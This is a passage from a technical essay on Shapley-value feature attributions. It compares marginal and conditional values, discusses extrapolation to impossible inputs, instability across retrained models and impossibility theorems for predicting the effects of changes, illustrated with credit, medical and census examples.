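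Datta and colleagues compared this measure with ordinary statistics of association on US census data. They trained models to predict whether a person has a high income, once with gender as an input and once without it. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender included and 0.215 without. For a decision tree, the disparity between men and women rose from 0.302 to 0.377 when they removed gender. Their measure fell to exactly zero in every case, but its definition guarantees this, so the zeros don't test the method. The more useful finding is that the associations gave little indication of whether the model had gender as an input.

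Replacing one input at a time misses some influences. Suppose a program approves only people who are both old and well paid. For someone young and badly paid, changing either input alone doesn't change the decision, but it would be odd to say that neither matters. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, replacing any one input at random could not change their classification. Datta and colleagues therefore replaced sets of inputs, measured how much adding each input to a set changed the set's influence, and averaged these changes using Shapley's rule.

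They used the result to write reports for individuals. One was for a 23-year-old man whom a model classified as low-income although he had declared $14,344 in capital gains. Only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin had counted against him. According to the report, the most influential inputs were his marital status, his relationship status in the household and his education.

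The definition that Datta and colleagues give for sets draws the replaced features together, from their joint distribution, as the marginal rule does. Two later papers, Sundararajan and Najmi's and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the method as drawing these features separately, from a product of their individual distributions. That description hides how close the method is to Janzing's.

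### A dummy in the program and a player in the game

Janzing and colleagues make their case against conditioning with two bits. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores the second bit. In the data the bits are always equal, and each pair, (0, 0) and (1, 1), occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1) the prediction is 1 and the average is 1/2. The two rules give these coalition values:

| Known or fixed | Conditional | Marginal |
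|---|---|---|
| Neither bit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both bits | 1 | 1 |

Under conditioning, the second bit contributes 1/2 when it is added first and nothing when it is added after the other bit, so it receives 1/4, the same as the bit the model uses. Under the marginal rule, the second bit receives 0 and the first receives 1/2.

As with education, the dummy axiom holds for v and fails for f. Janzing and colleagues, who call the axiom sensitivity, show this by treating each column as a function whose two arguments record whether each bit is known. The conditional column depends on its second argument, since its value rises from 1/2 to 1 when only the second bit becomes known. The second bit is therefore not a dummy player in that game.

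Under the marginal rule, the axiom holds for the program too, because every dummy of the program is also a dummy of the game. If f ignores input i, then f(x_S, X_rest) is the same whether the value of i comes from the applicant or a stranger, so v(S ∪ {i}) always equals v(S).

Sundararajan and Najmi had reached the same diagnosis without the language of causation, and they found more extreme cases. In one, the model is f = y², and nearly all cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. For a rare case with x = 5 and y = 5, the prediction is 25 and the average is about 2.5. Conditional values give x and y 11.25 each, because either value alone identifies the case. If conditioning means finding exact matches in the data, anyone whose every recorded value is unique gets an equal share for each feature, whatever the model does. An analyst can average over near matches instead, but Sundararajan and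 Najmi found that the attributions changed with how close a match had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose this.

They also trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave some credit to the other seven. They worry that even if a developer complied with a regulator's ban on using a feature, an auditor might still see a substantial attribution to that feature and conclude that the model was sensitive to it.

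"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proposes stating the axioms for the model itself. It proves that only Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from one chosen reference case, satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry and two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not affect its attribution. The second is that if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value must not lower its attribution. Someone still has to choose the reference case, which the paper regards as useful flexibility. A lender, for example, could give the reference case the applicant's own age to keep age, which she cannot change, out of the explanation. Where no reference case stands out, the paper suggests averaging the attributions over many reference cases drawn from the population, which gives the marginal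 Shapley value.

Sundararajan and Najmi count the effect of this averaging as a failure of the symmetry axiom. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs, each of which is 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90 percent of cases and the second in 50 percent. For the input (2, 2), the first receives 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and the second 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, although both have the same value and play the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues find this sensible, because the value further from its average moves the output further from the average output. Their reply is convincing if an attribution is a share of the gap between one prediction and the average. It also implies that marginal values depend on the population from which the averages are taken.

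### Tests that assume the answer

Janzing and colleagues then compared the two rules numerically. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]).

The first test used three simulated, normally distributed features. It fixed one coefficient at zero and drew the other coefficients, the dependence between features and the case to explain at random 1,000 times. A second version had ten features, three with zero coefficients. In both versions, marginal values were closer to the chosen answer than conditional values were, and the marginal values were most precise for features the model ignored.

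The other test used 10,299 smartphone sensor recordings of people doing everyday activities. Each recording had 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The features were dependent in realistic ways because the activity was a common cause of them. The marginal values again did better.

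The marginal values were almost bound to do well in these tests, because the correct answer is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is what the marginal rule gives for any linear model. Apart from sampling error, the tests compared the marginal values with themselves. Aas and colleagues took conditional values as the correct answer in their simulations, so neither set of experiments can decide between the rules.

Linear models serve as the yardstick because anyone can read the coefficients and see what the model does with each input. That is a good reason if the question is about the model. But the clerk who hasn't opened the file wants to know how much a fact about the applicant improves a guess at her score, and for that the clerk also needs the correlation between the inputs.

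### How the word "interventional" travelled

Much of the confusion comes from a mismatch in the 2017 SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined conditional values, but Kernel SHAP computes marginal ones. They presented the step from conditional to marginal values as the first of two optional simplifications. If the features are independent, one can average over the whole population, and if the model is also linear, one can plug in the average of each absent feature.

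There were two ways to close the gap. Aas and colleagues changed the computation to fit the definition. Janzing and colleagues changed the definition to fit the computation, and said that they wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP in the first way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* sorts the methods by what each defines and what each computes:

| Method | Defined as | Computes |
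|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Conditional | Marginal |
| Method of Datta and colleagues | Marginal | Marginal |
| Tree SHAP, "interventional" option | Marginal | Marginal |
| Method of Aas and colleagues | Conditional | Conditional |

Tree SHAP, a fast procedure for models built from decision trees, also has an option that is neither clearly interventional nor clearly conditional. It weights the branches of each tree by the number of training cases that went down them. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but they note that it cannot credit a feature the trees never use, because the trees hold no information about it. According to the SHAP package's documentation, the default setting, "auto", selects the interventional option if the user supplies background data and the branch-counting option otherwise, so two analysts who keep the default can get different kinds of attributions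 for the same model.

The same documentation says that the interventional option handles dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. When the software changes the education field, it leaves the distribution of incomes as it was. It therefore doesn't account for the effect of education on income, although a loan officer could easily take the quoted phrase to mean that it does.

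The broader reading would be correct if the causal graph were flat, with no arrows from one feature to another. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations, describes this case and says that data generally do not come from such a process. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives an example about salaries in which a variable A affects the outcome only through other variables. Marginal values for A are zero for every person, and the paper gives this as one reason for calling marginal values unreliable. The criticism is fair if the values are meant to explain salaries, but zero is correct if they are meant to explain a program that does not use A.

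Even careful surveys can encourage the broader reading. Sarpong and Commey list "mechanism discovery" among the natural uses of marginal values, assuming the features can be changed independently. That assumption always holds for a program's input fields but usually fails for a person's education and income.

### One right method, two, or none

Janzing and colleagues consider marginal values correct and conditional values a conceptual error. Their derivation shows that the marginal rule gives the average output after someone sets the inputs. But by starting with the question of how far each input is responsible for the output, they assume that this average is what everyone who asks for an explanation wants to know.

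*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which Lundberg and Lee wrote with Chen and Janizek, makes the choice between marginal and conditional values depend on the purpose. An applicant whom a bank has turned down wants an explanation that is "true to the model", because the bank's model decided her case. She should get marginal values, and an experiment with loan data supports this. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to be "true to the data". Many models may fit the data equally well, so it matters little which genes one of them used. Conditional values did better in an experiment with leukaemia genes. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues do not think the dummy axiom is useful in every application. They still recommend being true to the model in most uses of explainable AI.

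Choosing between conditional and marginal Shapley values by purpose is better than declaring one winner, but the slogans "true to the data" and "true to the model" overstate what the methods do. Conditional values still describe the output of a particular model, and being true to the data in this sense is not the same as finding a mechanism in nature. Marginal values also depend on the data, because they average the model's output over it.

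Chen and colleagues hope that future work will remove the choice between the rules by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which both rules agree. The credit example suggests that one would then have to choose between rewritings instead. One could replace income with the part of it that education does not predict, R = X₂ − 0.8 · X₁, which is −0.3 for the applicant. The score is then 8 · X₁ + 10 · R, and if R is independent of education, both rules give 8 points to education and −3 to R. Or one could keep income and replace education with the part that income does not predict, in which case income gets 5 points and the remainder 0. Both rewritings leave the program's output unchanged, and the correlation gives no reason to prefer either.

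Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22". Conditional values require a model of how the features depend on one another, for up to 2ⁿ coalitions, and they change with the list of features. Marginal values avoid these problems but require running the model on combinations of inputs unlike any it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuited to be a general measure of feature importance. The dilemma is hard to escape for anyone who wants one number for every purpose, but someone who asks only how the program responds to its inputs faces just the problem of unfamiliar input combinations.

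### Equally good models that disagree

A description of one model can be accurate and still depend on chance in how that model was trained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the attributions of the model it describes, a stable one does not change when the model is retrained on the same data, and a complete one ranks every pair of features without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the prediction.

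No ranking of two collinear features can always be faithful, stable and complete, because some models of nearly equal quality rank the features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must match each model's order, but a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't contain a tie. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof by computer. They also found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

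How unevenly a single model divides importance between two equally relevant, correlated features depends on the type of model. In an idealised account of gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, one feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8 times. For a Lasso the ratio is infinite, because the model keeps one feature and drops the other. In random forests, which train their trees separately, the imbalance shrinks as trees are added.

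The main example from Caraker and colleagues is a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first in the rest. They conclude that chance determines whether a compliance report names income as the main reason for refusals. Conditional Shapley values do not avoid the problem if the two features have equal causal effects.

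The theorem concerns rankings over many cases, but a small example shows what it means for one applicant. Suppose education and income predict repayment equally well, and training could produce either f = 10 · X₁ or f = 10 · X₂. The first program gives the applicant, with education 1 and income 0.5, a score of 10, and her marginal attributions are 10 for education and 0 for income. The second gives her a score of 5, with attributions of 0 and 5. Each pair of attributions is correct for its own program, and Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. The random choice between the programs happens in training, before anyone asks for an explanation, and it changes her score as well as the reasons for it.

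One proposal is to average the importance of each feature over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces the share of flips to below 1 percent and reports ties between interchangeable features. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features are informative, but is less suitable for the applicant. Averaging her attributions from the two programs gives 5 for education and 2.5 for income, which are the exact marginal values for a third program, f = 5 · X₁ + 5 · X₂. If the lender runs the second program, education had no part in her score, yet the average would attribute most of the score to education.

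## Running the model on combinations that do not occur

To compute marginal Shapley values, software keeps some of a person's own values and takes the rest from another person. When features depend on one another, the resulting combination may not fit any real person. Rozenfeld gives the example of a program whose inputs include age and whether someone has a driving licence. Keeping "licensed" and drawing ages from the whole population produces licensed drivers under 16. Mase, Owen and Seiler mention patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, and people who finished high school before they were born, in *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022).

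*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives an example in which almost every mixed case is impossible. A model has two normally distributed features, X₁ and X₂, and a third computed from them, X₃ = X₁ · X₂. Finding v({1, 2}) means fixing X₁ and X₂ at one person's values and drawing X₃ from other people, whose X₃ will almost never equal the product of the two fixed values.

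The credit applicant's mixtures are improbable but not impossible. If education and income are normally distributed, people with her education have incomes that average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The calculation of v({education}) pairs her education with everyone's incomes, including some of −2, which is more than 4.5 standard deviations below the average for her education. This does no harm with the formula 10 · X₂, which works the same way everywhere, but a neural network or a set of decision trees might not work the same way on such rare combinations.

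### What an impossible input can show

The program's output for an impossible input is a fact about the program, but it may not help explain a real prediction. Mase and colleagues construct a function that is nonzero only at an impossible input, and a version with two features shows the difficulty. Suppose a form records whether someone has children and whether their first child is a boy. Nobody without children can have a boy as their first child. Suppose also that the other three combinations are equally common, and that the program outputs 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for the others.

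Every real person gets 0 and the average is 0, so there is no gap to divide. Yet for a childless person,

v({children}) = P(first child is a boy) = 1/3

because keeping "no children" and drawing the other entry from the population produces the impossible form a third of the time. The other coalition values are all 0. The marginal attributions are therefore 1/6 for having no children and −1/6 for the entry about a boy, while the conditional Shapley values are both 0. An engineer checking how the program handles contradictory forms would want to know about that output of 1. It has no bearing on why the childless person got 0.

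The attributions can also be far larger than the prediction. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, point out that when features obey a constraint, many different formulas give the same output for every real case. Take the engineered feature again, with X₁ and X₂ independent and averaging 0, and a case with the values (1, 2, 2). These three programs all output 2 for it, and they agree on every other real case too, but their marginal attributions differ:

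| Program | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X₁ · X₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 · X₃ − 99 · X₁ · X₂ | −99 | −99 | 200 |

Each row is correct for its own program. But accuracy on real data gives no reason to prefer one program over another, so the attributions partly reflect behaviour on combinations that do not occur, which the data cannot determine. A model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can therefore make its marginal attributions look harmless even when its decisions about real people are harmful.

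### Extrapolation in practice

The best-known experiments on this problem concern permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. It runs the model on the same kind of mixed case, though it is not a Shapley value. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) notes that when the inputs include sex and pregnancy, permutation importance runs the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

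Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases in each of 50 simulations and averaged the results. When the features were independent, they ranked in the order of their weights for all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above the other three features with a weight of 1 in the forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The order stayed correct for the linear models.

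A smaller simulation explains the result for forests. The outcome depended on x₁ alone, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Where there were training cases, the forests' predictions correctly followed x₁. Almost no cases had a high x₁ and a low x₂, so each tree's prediction for that combination was an average of cases from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on. Changing x₂ in that region therefore changed the prediction. The importance that shuffling gave to x₂ correctly measured how these forests behaved, but it was misleading about what they had learned from the data.

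*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in a standard dataset of Boston house values. The most accurate model in the paper was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. For one house it predicted a value of 6.0, where the average is about 22.5, and the SHAP value for the property-tax feature was 448. Large negative values for other features cancelled it out, much as in the last row of the table above. The calculation had used predictions as low as −1,000 for this house.

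When the shuffling was restricted so that the new cases stayed close to real ones, the regression's permutation importance for the large-building-lot feature fell from about 220 to 0.72 with one method of restriction and to 54 with another. In a random forest, the restriction made little difference. How much unrealistic inputs distort an explanation thus depends heavily on the model, and high accuracy on real cases does not prevent the distortion.

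The fall from 220 to 0.72 isn't all due to removing bad extrapolation, though. Borgonovo and colleagues also applied restricted shuffling to the true function from Hooker and Mentch's simulation. That function extrapolates perfectly, yet the importance of each of the first two features fell from 0.167 when they were independent to 0.033 when their correlation was 0.9. Unrestricted shuffling gives 0.167 in both cases. The restricted measure is lower for correlated features because it measures a different quantity, namely what a feature adds to the information in the others.

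Comparable figures for Shapley values are scarce. Borgonovo and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of how strongly extrapolation affects SHAP, and they did not recompute the 448 without the unrealistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight kinds of Shapley value in 2026 but left out the kinds restricted to realistic inputs, because they need extra models or assumptions that often don't suit fast production systems.

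### Averaging over realistic cases only

Frye and colleagues avoid unrealistic inputs by using conditional Shapley values, which they call "on-manifold" values. The data manifold is the part of the input space where real cases lie. The researchers used neural networks to adapt both the Monte Carlo and the regression approach to data with many features. The regression version uses one network for all coalitions and is more stable but less flexible.

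Earlier comparisons of conditional and marginal values had treated one rule's results as the correct answer. Frye and colleagues devised a test with a more independent correct answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In normal cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden quantity. In the 1 percent that were outliers, the first five were readings of its opposite. A detector classified every case correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions.

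Marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation did badly because mixing two normal cases with opposite hidden quantities produces an artificial outlier, so it compared real outliers with artificial ones. This is a fair objection to using marginal values to explain what makes a case unusual.

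Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. Conditional values for the original forest, averaged over many people, closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature to a newly trained forest. They write that such values represent dependence on a feature's "information content", not algebraic dependence. In a related test, two networks gave the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people in census data, but the marginal value for sex was zero for one of them. Conditional values gave similar explanations of both networks.

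That is a return to the passive reading, and another of their examples shows why it matters. A model predicts death from the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment. For mild cases, the predicted risk is 20 percent with light treatment and 10 percent with intensive treatment. For severe cases, it is 90 and 80 percent. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill and treatment matches severity 90 percent of the time. A severely ill patient who receives intensive treatment has a predicted risk of 80 percent, 30 points above the average:

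| Attribution in percentage points | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 35 | −5 |
| Conditional | 19 | 11 |

The conditional value for treatment is positive because learning that a patient receives intensive treatment suggests a severe illness. A doctor who read that value as the effect of changing the treatment would expect lighter treatment to lower the predicted risk, but entering lighter treatment into this program raises it by 10 points. Frye and colleagues count the negative sign as a fault of marginal values because they want a feature's average attribution to represent its share of the model's accuracy. The negative sign is correct, however, when the question is how the program's output responds to a change in its input.

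Mase and colleagues avoid running the model on new inputs altogether. In their method, cohort Shapley, v(S) is the average of the existing predictions for actual people who resemble the target person on the features in S. This requires only a list of past predictions, so they could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, and estimate the importance of race even though race was not an input. They consider giving credit to features the model does not use desirable. But because the method never runs the program on an altered input, the results cannot show how the program would respond to one.

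### Discarding the unrealistic results of an intervention

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise. They keep the intervention but count only the realistic cases it produces:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

Z is a region of realistic inputs, such as the smallest region that contains 99.9 percent of the population. If the intervention sets only the program's inputs, one fills in the absent features from the whole population, discards every resulting combination outside Z and averages the output over the rest. The attributions then sum to the prediction minus the average prediction within Z, so the baseline also changes slightly.

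The program's behavior outside Z cannot affect these values. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with a program that used only X₁, when X₂ had a correlation of 0.85 with it. Without the restriction, interventional values never ranked X₂ above X₁ for the original program, but they did in more than half of 500 cases after the researchers altered the program outside the realistic region. With the restriction, the share rose only from 4 percent to about 10 percent. Conditional values ranked X₂ first in more than 30 percent of cases even before the alteration.

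The 4 percent is the cost of the restriction, which Taufiq and colleagues describe as a loss of "causal accuracy". The credit applicant's attributions show where it comes from. Suppose an analyst discards every mixed case whose income is too far from the typical income for its education, measured in the standard deviations of 0.6 given earlier. The applicant's 5 points then divide as follows:

| Mixed cases kept | v({education}) | Education | Income |
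|---|---|---|---|
| All (marginal values) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Within 3 standard deviations | 2.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Within 2 standard deviations | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Within 1 standard deviation | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional values, for comparison | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The program ignores education in every row, but education gains credit because the filter removes more of the low incomes when education is high. This restores the correlation that the intervention had removed. The stricter the filter, the closer the attributions come to the conditional ones, and nothing in the program determines how strict the filter should be.

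Taufiq and colleagues prove that, when the intervention is on the inputs alone, an unused feature is certain to receive zero credit if Z sets a separate range for each feature and excludes none of the unused feature's values. But separate ranges cannot exclude a licensed 15-year-old, because the age and the licence are each ordinary on their own, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of filter the problem calls for. Their defence is that zero credit could itself mislead, because a program that ignores a feature may be indistinguishable, on realistic inputs, from one that uses it. This is reasonable if "the model" means its behaviour on real cases, but a lender who has to say whether the program reads the education field needs "the model" to mean the program itself.

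### Whether the problem is only practical

Rozenfeld accepts that marginal values rely on impossible combinations of inputs, but he considers this a practical problem. The data are sparse in places and models extrapolate badly, but in his view neither fact undermines the causal justification for setting the inputs. Anyone can still enter an age of 15 and a driving licence and see what the program returns.

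He is right about model-level claims. The intervention on the program is well defined, and its result is true even though no such driver exists. Often, though, no intervention in the world matches it. For example, nobody can change a product without changing at least one of the numbers multiplied. Rozenfeld expects that the practical problems can often be at least partly remedied, but the obvious remedies have drawbacks. Retraining a model to extrapolate better produces a different model, whose attributions don't explain the old one's decisions, and filtering the inputs changes what the attributions measure.

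Comparing a case with a similar one makes unrealistic combinations less likely. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) proposes pairwise Shapley values, which explain the difference between two actual cases, such as two similar houses. Any feature on which the two cases match drops out of the explanation. In a test on house prices, the attributions for several features that should raise the price generally became more consistent with the features' values as the two houses became more alike.

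The question is narrower because it concerns one comparison, not the whole population, but it is still about how the program responds to its inputs. For example, the credit applicant could compare herself with someone who has the same education and an income of 0.2. Their scores are 5 and 2, so the whole 3-point difference is attributed to income, and the program scores only people who exist.

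## Why an attribution does not in general predict the effect of a change

In the comparison between the two applicants, the attribution does predict the effect of a change. If the first applicant entered an income of 0.2 instead of 0.5, her score would fall by exactly the 3 points attributed to income. Sarpong and Commey treat this as the general rule when they say that a marginal Shapley value gives the change in the prediction if someone forced the feature to its baseline value. Their claim is correct for additive models but can fail for any model in which features interact, even though the calculation consists of interventions on the program's inputs.

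### Where the claim is correct

An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

The functions can have any shape. The marginal values work out as they do for a linear model. When feature i joins a coalition, its term changes from the population average E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)] to gᵢ(xᵢ) and every other term stays the same, so the contribution is identical for every coalition:

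φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

For a linear model, the attribution for feature i reduces to βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). This is the average drop in the model's output if someone replaces the person's value of feature i with a randomly chosen person's value and leaves the other inputs alone.

That is Sarpong and Commey's claim, provided that "baseline value" means a random draw. The claim need not hold if the term means the feature's average value. Suppose g₁(x₁) = x₁² and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. When x₁ = 1, the attribution is 1 − 1 = 0, yet changing x₁ to its average of 0 lowers the output by 1. The two meanings coincide if a single reference case supplies all the baseline values.

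Differences between attributions are more useful still. If x and x′ are two cases, the population averages cancel:

φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

The right-hand side is the exact effect of changing input i from x′ᵢ to xᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. For example, the doctor's heart-disease model gave age an attribution of −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and zero for one aged 53. If the model is additive and the attributions are marginal values, changing the age entry from 43 to 53 raises the predicted risk by exactly 0.22. But the two attributions don't show that the model is additive, so the doctor has to learn that from somewhere else.

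### One comparison among many

When contributions interact, a person's Shapley value can differ from what would be lost without them. The market stall earns 100 euros a day. If the baker stays at home, it loses 60 euros, although the baker's Shapley value is 40. If the coffee seller stays at home, it loses 80, although the coffee seller's value is 60. The two losses add up to 140 because both include the 40 euros that the stall earns only when both people work. The Shapley values have to add up to 100, so they cannot both equal the losses.

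This argument applies to every attribution method that satisfies completeness. If the effects of resetting the features one at a time don't add up to the prediction minus the baseline, the attributions cannot all equal those effects. Sarpong and Commey's example, the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), is one such case. With baseline values of 0, each attribution is 1/2, but resetting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1.

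In the Shapley formula, the effect of forcing feature i to its baseline is the contribution that i makes when it joins last. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that this is only one of the contributions in the average. Its weight is 1/n, or 5 percent in a model with 20 features. The other 95 percent of the weight is spread over 524,287 comparisons in which at least one other feature is also set to its baseline.

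An attribution can overstate the effect of a change as well as understate it. Kumar and colleagues discuss beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and carry at least one of two mutations. If long wings count as 1, Shapley's rule gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation for a beetle that lives at that temperature and carries both. At a different temperature the beetle would not grow long wings, an effect of 1, while removing either mutation alone would have no effect. Kumar and colleagues argue from this case that people look for the necessary cause, here the temperature, and that an additive split among all three factors obscures it.

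### Equal attributions with different effects

Many people who read an attribution want to know what happens if a feature moves further from the baseline, or moves by one unit. Let f = x₁ · x₂ again, with independent features that both average 0, and take the input (2, 3). The expected output is 0 with nothing known, and it is still 0 with only one feature known, because the other averages to 0. It becomes 6 when both are known. Each feature therefore receives 3. Averaging out either feature costs all 6 points, while one more unit of x₁ adds 3 and one more unit of x₂ adds 2. The attribution of x₁ matches the effect of one more unit only by coincidence, as other inputs with the same output show:

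| Input | Attributions | Loss from averaging out either feature | One more unit of x₁ | One more unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 3 and 3 | 6 | +3 | +2 |
| (1, 6) | 3 and 3 | 6 | +6 | +1 |
| (0.5, 12) | 3 and 3 | 6 | +12 | +0.5 |

Conditional and marginal values agree here because the features are independent, so switching from one to the other would not help. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that for a product of d such features, each feature's attribution is f(x)/d, whatever value the feature takes.

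For a linear model, one could divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline equally among all the features that contribute anything. This rule satisfies completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but not additivity. Equal shares wouldn't help someone who wanted to know which changes would move a linear model's output most, yet Shapley's rule gives equal shares for the product.

Another example has a single feature, x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is f = 2 − (x − 1)², so its average output is 0. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2 and the attribution is +2. This output is the maximum, so moving x in either direction lowers it, to 1 at x = 0 or x = 2, though the person may well conclude from the attribution that a higher x would raise it.

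A model with one feature is additive, so Sarpong and Commey's claim is correct here, and replacing x with a random value would lower the output by 2 on average. The mistake is to infer that, because the current value of x gives a higher output than a typical value does, moving x even further from the typical value would raise the output more.

### No guarantee of beating a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures extend beyond a few odd formulas. It considers a user with a yes-or-no question about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. The user may apply any rule to the attributions to reach an answer, including one that involves chance.

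A rule's quality depends on its sensitivity, the probability of answering yes when yes is correct, and its specificity, the probability of answering no when no is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions has a higher sum.

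The theorem covers all attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. Together, the two properties imply that feature i's attribution in such a model is gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

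The formula compares the output at the person's own value with an average over the whole population, and that average says almost nothing about values close to the person's own. Three scoring programs for the credit applicant, whose income is 0.5, illustrate this. Suppose incomes are normally distributed and none of the programs uses education:

| Program | Score at 0.5 | Average score | Attribution for income | Score at 0.8 |
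|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 · X₂ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 − 10 · X₂ for incomes from 0 to 1, otherwise −2.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 for incomes from 0 to 1, otherwise −2.6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

All three programs would give the applicant the same explanation, with 0 points for education and 5 for income. A higher income would raise her score under the first program, lower it under the second and not change it under the third. Any rule she uses to predict from the attributions whether a higher income would raise her score must give the answer yes with the same probability p for each program, because the attributions are the same. The rule's sensitivity is then at most p, because yes is correct for the first program, and its specificity is at most 1 − p, because no is correct for the second.

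The general proof works the same way and needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough for a model to behave one way near the person's values and another way far from them. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, part of the reference population must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, so that changing the model's behaviour outside it can bring the average to any desired level. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the result extends to questions about recourse and about spurious features, which are features a model should not rely on.

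The theorem limits what anyone can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as marginal Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey's introduction describes a different result, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values, which can attribute to one feature the effect of another feature correlated with it. In the credit example, conditional values also fail to predict the effect of a change. The applicant's values were the same at both lenders, but entering a higher income would raise her score only at the lender that uses income.

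The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is the model's slope in each feature at the person's input, because the gradient isn't complete. At (2, 3) the gradient of x₁ · x₂ is (3, 2), which matches the effects of raising each feature separately by one unit. But in general a gradient is reliable only for small changes. It doesn't show that the second program's score drops abruptly from 0 to −2.8 when income rises above 1.

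### How ordinary models behave

A defender of attributions can fairly object that the theorem concerns the worst case. No lender would use a program that lowers the score as income rises from 0 to 1. Even without a guarantee, attributions may still predict the effect of a change correctly most of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond with experiments and an average-case result, which proves that in one setting where the model is random, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. That is a high error rate for a doctor or a lender. But random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the bound still allows attributions to be much more accurate than guessing.

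The experiments are stronger evidence against the objection. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, took 20 examples, and used attributions to answer yes-or-no questions about how the networks behaved. They tried 40 thresholds for turning an attribution into an answer, and plotted the share of correct yes answers against the share of false ones at each threshold. The curves for complete and linear methods lay near the diagonal line that guessing produces, where the two shares are equal.

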